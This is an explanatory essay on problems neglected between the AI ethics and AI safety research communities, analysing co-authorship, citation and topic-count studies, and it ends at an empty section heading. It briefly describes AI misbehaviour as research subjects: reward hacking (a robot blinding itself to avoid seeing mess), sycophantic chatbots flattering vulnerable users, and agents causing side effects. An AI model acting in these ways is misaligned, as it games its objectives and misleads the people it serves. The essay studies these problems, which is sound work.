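# Problems that fall between the AI ethics and AI safety communities

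## The two communities and how a problem can be left by both

Two research communities try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The AI ethics community studies harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. The AI safety community studies how capable systems could be misused, pursue the wrong goals or escape human control. Their researchers come from different disciplines, publish in different places and have argued for years about whose problems deserve attention.

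Some problems belong partly to each community, and each has reason to care about them but also reason to think the other is working on them. For example, an AI agent (a system that takes actions for a user instead of only answering questions) can harm a stranger's interests. A chatbot can flatter someone in the middle of a mental health crisis. Monitoring that an organisation set up for one purpose can spread to others without anyone choosing that outcome.

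### Where the communities come from

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. It adds that many people now in the AI safety community want above all to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction.

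On the safety side, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems that people in the field still cite. The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful results that nobody expected. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that the system causes damage on the way to its goal (side effects) or finds a trick that satisfies only the letter of the goal (reward hacking). The designer may have the right objective but find it impractical to check often. Even with a good objective that can be checked, the system may fail because it experiments dangerously while learning or meets conditions unlike those it was trained on.

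"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster, or switches off its own vision so that it can't find any mess. No such robot had hurt anyone. The paper argues about how harm could arise, for instance that a badly written objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, and it proposes experiments. Amodei and colleagues avoided superintelligence scenarios, which they thought invited imprecise speculation. They also wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, but they focused on a different class of problem.

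Two years later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. It first examined the data that researchers used to test such products. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the subjects had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A classifier that misclassified a third of those women would lose about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, which is easy to overlook.

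Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. The gender-classification products they tested misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and never more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They connected this to policing: at least 117 million Americans were in face-recognition networks that law enforcement could search, and a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect. But guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person, and they did not measure wrongful accusations, so the link to policing is a reasonable inference rather than something they showed.

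The two papers disagree about very little, but they differ in which harms they treat as worth studying and what they would accept as proof. *Gender Shades* examines harm to a specific group from products already on sale, and its evidence is an audit with a separate error rate for each group. *Concrete Problems* considers harm that could fall on anyone in the room, and its evidence is a plausible mechanism that someone could reproduce in an experiment. An audit is hard to dismiss but covers only existing systems, while a mechanism can cover systems nobody has built yet but leaves open how often it operates in practice. Bristow and colleagues say these differences reflect different values, since safety research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. However, they trace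 the root disagreement to the factual question of how likely it is that AI agents will one day escape control.

The two communities also publish in different places. Buolamwini and Gebru presented their work at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now FAccT, which is one of the two main outlets for AI ethics, along with the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled roughly equal collections of papers from the two sides for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they took the ethics papers from the proceedings of these two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they expanded an earlier collection by going through the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They note that new safety results often circulate as preprints (papers posted without peer review)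 and as posts on forums such as LessWrong.

By 2026 Dario Amodei and Timnit Gebru, who had each helped write one of these founding papers, were on opposite sides of a public quarrel. In late September Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, joined other executives at the White House for the signing of a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs, AI Researcher Timnit Gebru Says*, that the talk of existential risk was overblown. She described the companies' lobbying as regulatory capture, an industry's attempt to shape the rules that bind it. Lennard (2026) had made a similar complaint in The Intercept two weeks earlier, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centers and AI weapons as the neglected harms. On the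 same day as Lennard's article, Futrelle (2026) argued the opposite in The Nation, another magazine of the American left. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, he urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

The research looks less polarised than the press coverage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that the two literatures were growing more alike, mostly because the wording of safety papers was changing. They warn that the cause may be AI writing tools making all scientific prose sound the same.

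### Whether there are really two sides

Bristow and colleagues think the binary is false. They reject the stereotypes of one camp that cares about bias, blames society and dismisses AI hype, and another that cares about extinction, looks for technical fixes and believes the hype. People also disagree about whether openly released models are dangerous, whether companies profit from talk of catastrophe, and how much anyone can steer the technology, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Some groups, including open-source developers and security professionals, belong to neither camp. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR's audience, likewise describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

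The names are also misleading. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction leaves out biased policing tools, which are a safety matter for the people they misidentify. The two stereotyped camps also both want stronger regulation, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and worry that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

An earlier argument concerns a different pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", which writers on AI used to sort much the same people. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through published definitions of the terms and found four separate questions packed into them:

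- how advanced the AI systems in question are (capabilities);
- how far in the future their effects on society lie (impacts);
- how well anyone understands the issue (certainty);
- how large the effects might be (extremity).

Capabilities and impacts are each a matter of degree. Putting them on separate axes shows that neither label covers the long-term effects of systems already in use. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether today's algorithms could make some inequalities irreversible, and how data-intensive applications are slowly changing norms of privacy. The labels also leave out the middle of each axis, such as the state of particular industries in five or ten years, or systems well beyond the present ones but far short of superintelligence.

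They also show how the labels cause people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom had not assumed that it would come soon. The two disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and feasible before then.

Prunkl and Whittlestone did not count papers to establish neglect. They relied on their knowledge of the field and on one earlier publication. They say most of their own research lies in the region they call neglected, which puts them in a good position to notice a gap but also gives them an interest in finding one. Their logical point, that describing the field as only two regions makes work in between hard to see, does not depend on this evidence.

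Both objections are strong reasons not to treat the labels as descriptions of what people believe, but much weaker reasons not to use "AI ethics community" and "AI safety community" as names for two groups of people who write, review and meet mostly among themselves. Bristow and colleagues grant that the groups come from different academic cultures and in many cases have not substantively interacted, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses co-authorship to measure how separate they are. Membership matters more than belief to whether a problem is neglected. A problem gets worked on when some conference accepts papers about it and some funder pays for them, and conferences and funders are often labelled as either ethics or safety.

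The two labels leave out lawyers, psychologists and sociologists who study AI without belonging to either community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their ethics collection omits legal, governance and philosophy journals. Finding that both communities have left a problem alone therefore doesn't show that everyone has.

### Three forms of neglect

The simplest case is a problem that neither community takes up. Bristow and colleagues give the example of fair access to frontier AI across the world, which they say fits neither camp's agenda and gets too little public debate. This is best treated as a possible example, because they mention it only in passing and offer no figures, and researchers can work steadily on a topic that is missing from public debate.

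More often, each community studies one half of a problem and almost nobody studies how the halves are connected, even if each is well researched. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's catalogue lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests, as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk. When a lonely person talks to an agreeable chatbot, these may be the same event. Yet measuring how often a model gives in to users doesn't show what happens to those users, and interviewing people who depend on a chatbot doesn't show what in its training made it so agreeable.

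Abstract definitions of problems can be studied together with real cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined its problems in the abstract. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of them with real use cases that fit the definitions, and looks for the parts of each case that the safety framework does not address.

The two communities also sometimes study the same thing under different names without using each other's results. The most likely example is explaining AI behaviour. Ethics researchers write about explainability, asking whether a person turned down by an automated system receives an explanation and can act on it. Safety researchers write about mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what computations a network performs internally in order to monitor and control it. Both want to know why the system produced a given output. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh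 list this among the strongest overlaps between the fields, but they also found recent ethics papers that give mathematical accounts of mechanistic interpretability, so some ideas do pass between them. Their comparison used titles and abstracts, which can show that two groups share a subject but not whether they read each other's work, for which citations are better evidence.

### Four ways of dealing with the divide

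Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the communities deal with their differences. In *radical confrontation*, people try mainly to discredit the other side. This can do some good because it openly raises questions such as who gets to decide what "real" safety work is. But it easily turns into attacks on motives, and it puts off newcomers and anyone with mixed views. In *disengagement*, researchers decline to discuss the disagreement, often saying that people should get on with the technical work, and crude views of the other side go uncorrected.

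In *compartmentalized coexistence*, which is friendlier, the communities share conferences and standards meetings, state their own priorities, and divide the work, with one handling fairness and the other alignment (making a system do what people want of it). In *critical bridging*, they set out where they disagree and choose particular problems to work on together, such as through joint evaluations or workshops where opponents test each other's claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, and they concentrate on shared problems rather than the harder task of reconciling worldviews.

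Coexistence may work for most problems, since one that lies wholly within fairness or wholly within alignment has a clear owner. When a problem needs both fields, each community can believe in good faith that the other is handling it. Nobody asks, because asking would mean discussing how the two agendas fit together, and coexistence lets everyone avoid that discussion. The two halves of the problem can then remain unjoined. Openly hostile communities would at least have a motive to point out the gap. Coexistence can also duplicate work, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect one field to rediscover concepts that the other already has and not cite them.

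The 2016 safety paper is a mild example of the arrangement. It supports fairness research in one clause and turns to other problems in the next. There is nothing wrong with one paper doing this, since a paper has to have a subject, but the omission becomes serious if every paper makes it.

The four modes classify behaviour, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not measure how common each mode is or count the problems neglected because of coexistence. Some of their results show that both communities work on misleading benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, malicious use. A problem on the boundary between the communities is therefore not always neglected, and each alleged case of neglect needs its own evidence.

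### Tests for neglect

Nearly every researcher thinks their own problem deserves more attention, so the complaint alone is weak evidence of neglect. Neglect can be checked by comparing a problem with similar ones. A neglected problem has few papers, no regular funder and no standard test.

Which papers to count depends on how a problem is neglected. If nobody has taken it up, counting the papers on it is enough. If each community studies a different half, only papers that treat both halves together should count, because adding up the papers on each half would make the problem look well covered. If the communities use different vocabularies, searching under only one will make the problem look less studied than it is.

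A regular funder has a standing programme around which a doctoral student could plan several years of work; a single grant does not qualify. A standard test is a benchmark or procedure that different groups can run and compare. *Gender Shades* shows why a standard test matters. An overall accuracy figure could hide the failures on darker-skinned women. Anyone with the new set of faces and the breakdown by skin type and sex could rerun the comparison on the next product.

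Another test is whether anyone is obliged to act on the problem. A company might be bound by law or by its own published commitments to measure a risk and respond to it, or a regulator might have a duty to investigate. A problem can pass every other test but fail this one. For example, it might have hundreds of papers, a steady funder and a respected benchmark that no company has to run.

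## Who works with whom, and who cites whom

If the two communities leave problems to each other, their members probably don't often work together. The largest attempt to measure this is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller posted in December 2025 and published in July 2026. They mapped co-authorship at twelve major conferences and concluded that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field. The divide in co-authorship is real but narrower than that figure suggests, and much less is known about who reads and cites whom.

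### Building the network

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four machine learning conferences, five language processing conferences, and three specialised ones: FAccT, AIES, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, this keyword filter had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each remaining paper's title and abstract whether its main contribution was to safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The two researchers checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

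The model filtered the papers, but their classification as safety or ethics depends on keywords. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number it matches from the safety and ethics lists combined. A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". For example, a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and is mixed. In total, 2,874 papers are pure safety, 2,959 are pure ethics and only 609 are mixed.

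Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, using the combined scores of their papers, so someone with nineteen pure safety papers and one pure ethics paper counts as a mixed author. They then dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse, leaving 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total.

### What the 83.1% counts

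The main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join people in the same community. Suppose A, B and C work on safety and have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. D, E and F work on ethics. D has written with E, and E with F, which makes two more links. C and D have also written a paper together. Five of the six links are within a community, so homophily is 83%. Assigning three safety labels and three ethics labels at random would give each link only a 40% chance of joining two people with the same label.

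The real network is similar, with an overall homophily of 83.1%. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% connect to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the two groups counts against each group but only once in the total. In the six-researcher example, the link between C and D is counted in both group figures, so three of the four links involving safety researchers are within their group (75%), as are two of the three involving ethics researchers (67%). In a large network with two groups of equal size, chance alone would give about 50% overall and 33% for each group. Roytburg and Miller also compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled or whose links they had rewired, and the real figures were higher than chance could plausibly explain.

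Of the 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed, meaning they work in both fields, while 27% are pure safety and 22% pure ethics. This seems to conflict with the finding that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field.

The paper's definition of homophily covers safety–safety and ethics–ethics links but gives no rule for mixed authors. The published percentages give a rough indication of how links were classified. If 73.5% of safety researchers' links are internal, there are 2.77 safety–safety links for every link between the two communities. The 68.2% for ethics implies 2.14 ethics–ethics links per cross-community link. Together, that is about 4.9 internal links out of every 5.9, or 83.1%, which matches the overall figure. So every link in the calculation is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, with no separate category for mixed authors.

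Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one side, presumably the side that most of that author's keywords came from. If they had left mixed authors out, homophily would be 100%, because every paper by a pure safety author scores 1 and every paper by a pure ethics author scores 0, so the two can't have written a paper together.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% figure as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own labels half of the authors are not exclusively focused on either. The figure shows only that most collaborations are between people who lean the same way. Two researchers who both write mainly about safety and sometimes about fairness would count as an in-group pair, even if the paper they wrote together was about fairness.

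The 51% figure is not a reliable measure of how many people work in both fields either. The safety keywords include terms as general as "testing" and "validation", so an ethics researcher could be classified as mixed for describing how they tested something.

The measure is also partly circular. A paper that two people wrote together counts towards both of their scores, which makes their labels more likely to match. If each has only two papers, the shared one is half of each person's record. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with any real preference for working within one's own community, so part of the gap between the real network and the shuffled ones comes from how the labels are assigned.

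Because researchers in any specialism mostly write with others in it, a more useful comparison would be with another pair of neighbouring fields labelled in the same way, such as computer vision and language processing. Roytburg and Miller don't make this comparison, so it is hard to say whether 83.1% is unusually high or normal for neighbouring specialisms.

### How far apart the communities are

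Another way to measure separation is to count the steps between two people. Co-authors are one step apart, people who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. Cross-community pairs are therefore about a fifth less likely to be this close than chance would predict.

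Their figures for pairs within each community put this in perspective:

| Within | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, because safety researchers are more closely connected to each other and anyone who reaches one can quickly reach many more. The rate of connection across the communities is low only compared with the average of the rates within each community, which is 19.3%. By seven steps, this gap has shrunk to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

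The gap is proportionally largest at three steps, where 1.8% of cross-community pairs are connected, compared with an average of 3.2% within communities. Short distances also matter most in practice, because people find collaborators through a colleague's colleague and hardly ever through a chain of seven.

### The people in between

Roytburg and Miller also looked at which authors connect the two fields. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. The top 1% of authors, around 46 people, were on 58.0% of the chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (In the abstract they attribute the second result to 5% of *papers*, but in the results they count authors.) They concluded that exchange between the fields depends on a few individuals and would be fragile without them.

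But when they shuffled the labels, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% carried 86.4%. Connections between any two arbitrary groups of these researchers would therefore depend almost as heavily on the same people. A few researchers have very many co-authors, and short chains tend to run through them regardless of whom the chains connect. Only about five of the 58 percentage points are related to the divide between safety and ethics.

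A second comparison kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were. In that network, the top 1% of authors carried 38.3% of the paths, so much of the concentration comes from some people having far more co-authors than others.

The evidence for fragility is even weaker. Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors in batches and report that connectivity fell much faster than in the comparison networks, but their table doesn't support this. After 100 removals, the share of paths carried by the top 1% drops to zero in the real network and in both comparison networks. After 200 removals, the top 5% still carry 50.8% of the paths, against 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% in the rewired network. A falling share may also mean only that the remaining paths are spread over more people, not that the communities are becoming less connected.

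Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which shows that they cross the divide more than others do. They also make the literature look more integrated than the people who write it. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, instead of authors who shared a paper, overall homophily was only 71.2%. For safety papers it was 46.5%, so more than half of their links led to ethics papers.

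One prolific author can have a large effect on this second network. Each of an author's safety papers is linked to each of their ethics papers, so someone with ten of each creates 100 links between the fields and only 90 within them. Some people have experience in both fields, and some of them are very productive, but counting links between papers exaggerates how many there are.

### Who is in the safety half

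All of these results depend on who is counted as a safety researcher. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reclassified 4,317 of the same papers, also with language models, under a narrower definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The new classification kept 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. Of the papers they had labelled safety, another 31% were about the reliability of ordinary models, such as whether an image classifier copes with unfamiliar pictures, and 32% were general machine learning that used safety vocabulary in some other sense.

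Neither definition is wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included robustness to unfamiliar conditions among its five problems. But most people who make image classifiers more reliable aren't socially part of the AI safety community, so their distance from ethics researchers is weak evidence of how the safety community behaves. Removing them from the network could make the divide look wider or narrower, and nobody has rerun the analysis to find out.

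The network also misses safety researchers who never submit to conferences. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because preprints haven't been peer reviewed and might be counted twice, and because any rule for choosing which to include would shape the network they were trying to measure. These reasons are sensible, but the decision excludes much of the work that safety researchers read.

For a smaller study, doctoral students in the social sciences hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that safety researchers treat as their canon, using forum discussions, literature searches and four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of those authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% of all the authors listed more than one affiliation across their papers, but these people made up over 60% of the authors who most often lay on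 the shortest paths between others. Most of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but they were less central than the elite universities because they collaborated less with outsiders.

Some of this closeness comes from the choice of papers. Landmark papers often have long author lists, and the ones chosen averaged at least nine names each. A single paper with 50 authors connects 1,225 pairs of people. The students gave such links less weight, but even a low-weight link counts as a connection. Readers of an early draft noted that fellowship programmes outside universities produce a lot of safety research with mentors who work elsewhere, which may make universities look more central than they are. The students also did not map ethics research in the same way, so their network can't show whether safety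 is unusually close-knit. Its most useful finding is that safety researchers in different kinds of institution are connected largely because people change jobs.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) identifies four channels through which ideas spread in the AI safety community: careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Only research papers produce co-authors, so author lists don't show much of what connects safety researchers.

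Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an AI safety community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and connected by shared offices, friendships and romantic relationships. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, researchers must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at mainstream conferences, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The article is journalism based on interviews, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is also a large funder of safety research. But its account suggests why a safety researcher who feels no hostility towards AI ethics might still never meet anyone from that field.

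### Who cites whom

Two groups can learn from each other's papers without working together. Citations would be the obvious evidence of this, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use them. They argued that writing a paper together shows full engagement with someone's research, while a citation is a one-way and noisy signal of how an idea was received. The students who mapped the 200 safety papers also decided against citations, because a citation may be praise or attack and they could not find a fair way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field.

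Co-authorship can't show influence. Roytburg and Miller say that their results measure social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still be passing between the fields. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) misses this caveat. It credits them with finding "high degrees of citation homophily", which they did not measure, and uses this to argue that conferences should have separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research.

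There seems to be no published count of citations between the two communities. One of the nearest studies, Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field*, is a project to map citations inside AI ethics. Another, *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), traced references between AI and other academic disciplines since 1950. It found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. That is some evidence that AI research as a whole has become more inward-looking, but the study doesn't separate safety from ethics.

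For the revised version of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to check the full text of 3,536 AI ethics and AI safety papers for any reference to the other field. It found none in about 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

A paper counts as referring to the other field if it merely names it, but might not count if it borrows a method from that field without saying so, so these figures can't be read as citation rates. Leaving out the other field isn't always a fault either, since a paper on fair lending has little reason to discuss loss of control. Still, safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, which doesn't fit the complaint that safety researchers are the ones who ignore the other field.

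Most of these references are superficial. The model also scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Based on these scores, it classified 95.4% of papers as disengagement and the remaining 163 as compartmentalized coexistence (72), critical bridging (59) or radical confrontation (32). Among papers that referred to the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers rejected its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers, and a simple citation count would have treated these rejections as exchange between the fields.

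The scores are less certain than the percentages suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand, and their agreement with the model was modest at first (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then read the model's explanations wherever scores differed and changed their own scores where they found them convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent check. Even so, serious exchanges would be rare unless they were many times more common than the model found.

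Papers that engage closely with the other field discuss values more often than papers that don't. About 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. No bridging or confrontational paper deals with making systems robust against attack or manipulation, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same tendency for almost all technical work, so researchers from the two fields rarely combine their ideas on how to build AI systems.

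## How many papers each problem gets

Several groups of researchers have sorted large collections of papers by subject to find out whether the AI ethics and AI safety communities, which rarely work together, still cover every problem between them. Their results agree on a rough ranking. Bias in automated decisions has hundreds of papers, while flattery by chatbots, emotional dependence on them, side effects of agents and surveillance have between five and a few dozen each. The exact numbers are much less certain because they depend on which papers each group collected and which subjects it looked for.

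### Three ways of counting

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 risks that ethics researchers write about and 56 that safety researchers write about. One of them then read the titles and abstracts of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and labelled each paper with up to three risks from these lists. The same person labelled every paper twice, once using only the list for the paper's own field and once using both lists together. The collection ends in July 2025.

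*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models instead. It analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics (FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO). A model sorted each abstract into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Each received one main topic.

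For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five companies and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for keywords. If half of a paper's authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper, so the totals are sums of fractions, not counts of papers.

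| Problem | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | 843 (automated decisions) | 1,778 | – |
| Privacy | 74 (mass data collection) | 949 | – |
| Surveillance | 22 (of workers) | 27 (including policing) | – |
| Racial harm | – | 254 (any main topic) | – |
| Jailbreaking and red-teaming | 82 | 422 | – |
| Reward hacking | 97 | – | Included in the 22 below |
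| Sycophancy | 5 | – | 22 (with persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking) |
| Emotional dependency on AI | 17 | – | 0 |
| Psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI | 5 | – | – |
| Side effects of greedy agents | 13 | – | – |
| Weapons and dangerous capabilities | 21 | 12 | – |
| Deskilling | 9 | – | – |
| Deepfakes | 18 | – | – |

A dash means that the study gave no comparable count. Strauss and colleagues, for example, sorted papers into broad groups for "ethics and bias" and "privacy and security", but each group covers much more than the problem in the table. The columns can't be added together because many papers appear in more than one collection.

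### Comparing like with like

Bias dominates the ethics papers so much that almost any other subject looks small beside it, so comparing similar problems is more useful. Sycophancy resembles reward hacking, because a model that flatters its users gets approval without doing the job that approval was supposed to measure. Reward hacking has 97 papers, but sycophancy has only five. Emotional dependency has 17, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 105 on the related problem of people trusting AI systems too much or too little.

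Surveillance is the third smallest of the 20 ethics topics that Silva and Oduro used, with 27 papers compared with 949 on privacy. The privacy category is so large partly because of machine learning conferences. It accounts for almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest. The category includes techniques for training a model without exposing the personal records in its data. An organisation could use these techniques perfectly and still monitor more people for more purposes every year, so the privacy papers are no substitute for research on surveillance.

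*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists side effects among its five problems, along with reward hacking, unsafe exploration and conditions unlike those in training. The same count has only 13 papers on side effects, compared with 138 on unsafe exploration and at least 119 on conditions unlike those in training. The figure of 13 is probably too low, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put side effects on their ethics list and their safety list has no equivalent. A safety paper on the subject may have been counted among the 145 about wrongly specified goals.

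The counts for the other two problems have the same weakness. Sycophancy is only on the safety list, and emotional dependency is only on the ethics list. If the published counts come from the round in which each paper was matched with its own field's list, an ethics paper about sycophancy could not have been one of the five papers.

When the two halves of a problem belong to different communities, the most important count is of papers that treat both halves. None of the three studies set out to measure this, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come close. They had a language model record the subjects of the 163 papers that engaged seriously with the other field or combined its ideas with their own. Their percentages imply three papers on sycophancy, seven on emotional distress caused by AI, and about 24 on surveillance and privacy combined. None of the subjects that came up in three or more papers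 matches the side effects of agents. These figures are generous, because a paper could receive many subject codes and might discuss some only briefly.

### How much the categories decide

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used a classifier to sort papers into safety or ethics. Their instructions for it said that safety includes the unforeseen negative consequences of highly capable systems, and that ethics includes privacy and effects on society. A paper about an agent that sends a stranger's medical records to the wrong person would fit both descriptions, but the classifier could give it only one label.

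Silva and Oduro also assigned each paper to a single field. Under their rules, a method for training models privately counts as ethics, while an attack that extracts private data from a language model counts as safety. They adapted their 19 safety topics from published research agendas, so the list is poorly suited to finding problems that those agendas leave out. Neither sycophancy nor side effects is among the topics. A paper on sycophancy would probably have been counted under "alignment training", which has 398 papers.

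The zero in the column for Strauss and colleagues has a similar explanation. They report that none of their 22 behavioural papers covered addiction or forming relationships with AI. But they found those papers by searching for words such as "sycophancy", "persuasive" and "addictive", and not for "companion", "attachment" or "relationship". They could easily have missed a paper about people falling in love with chatbots. The 17 papers on emotional dependency in the first column show that such work existed by mid-2025.

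Labeling errors by people and models matter less than these choices. One person assigned all of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's topic labels, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. But even if that person had missed as many sycophancy papers as they found, the total would be ten, about a tenth of the figure for reward hacking. Silva and Oduro checked their labels with a second model. The two models agreed on whether ethics or safety was a real aim for 85% of papers, but this is only moderately better than chance because most papers pass that test. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements on the most important labels and judged the original label right in 96 of 131 cases.

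All these studies used only titles and abstracts. They are more likely to miss work on sycophancy and side effects than work on bias, because researchers often measure the first two as items in a general test of a model, and an abstract has no room to list every item.

The counts also depend on the dates each collection covers. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, 1,282 are from 2025. Strauss and colleagues' collection ends in March 2025 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's in July 2025, so both miss much of the recent growth. None of the counts includes papers from 2026.

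### Growth without much mixing

In 2020, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers, 0.5% of all the papers they accepted. By 2025, safety's share was 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and in 2025 safety overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

Little of this growth occurred at the ethics conferences. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at FAccT, AIES or EAAMO, which published 1,708 papers in total. By contrast, about two-thirds of ethics research appeared at the machine learning and language conferences. Someone who attends NeurIPS can therefore hear about both fields, while people who go only to the ethics conferences will see very little safety research.

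The growth was uneven across subjects. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60% were about attacking models, constraining them or testing them for threats.

Despite this shift towards chatbots and their misuse, the share of safety abstracts mentioning harm to people barely changed. Silva and Oduro found that it was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25.

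### What each community uses as evidence

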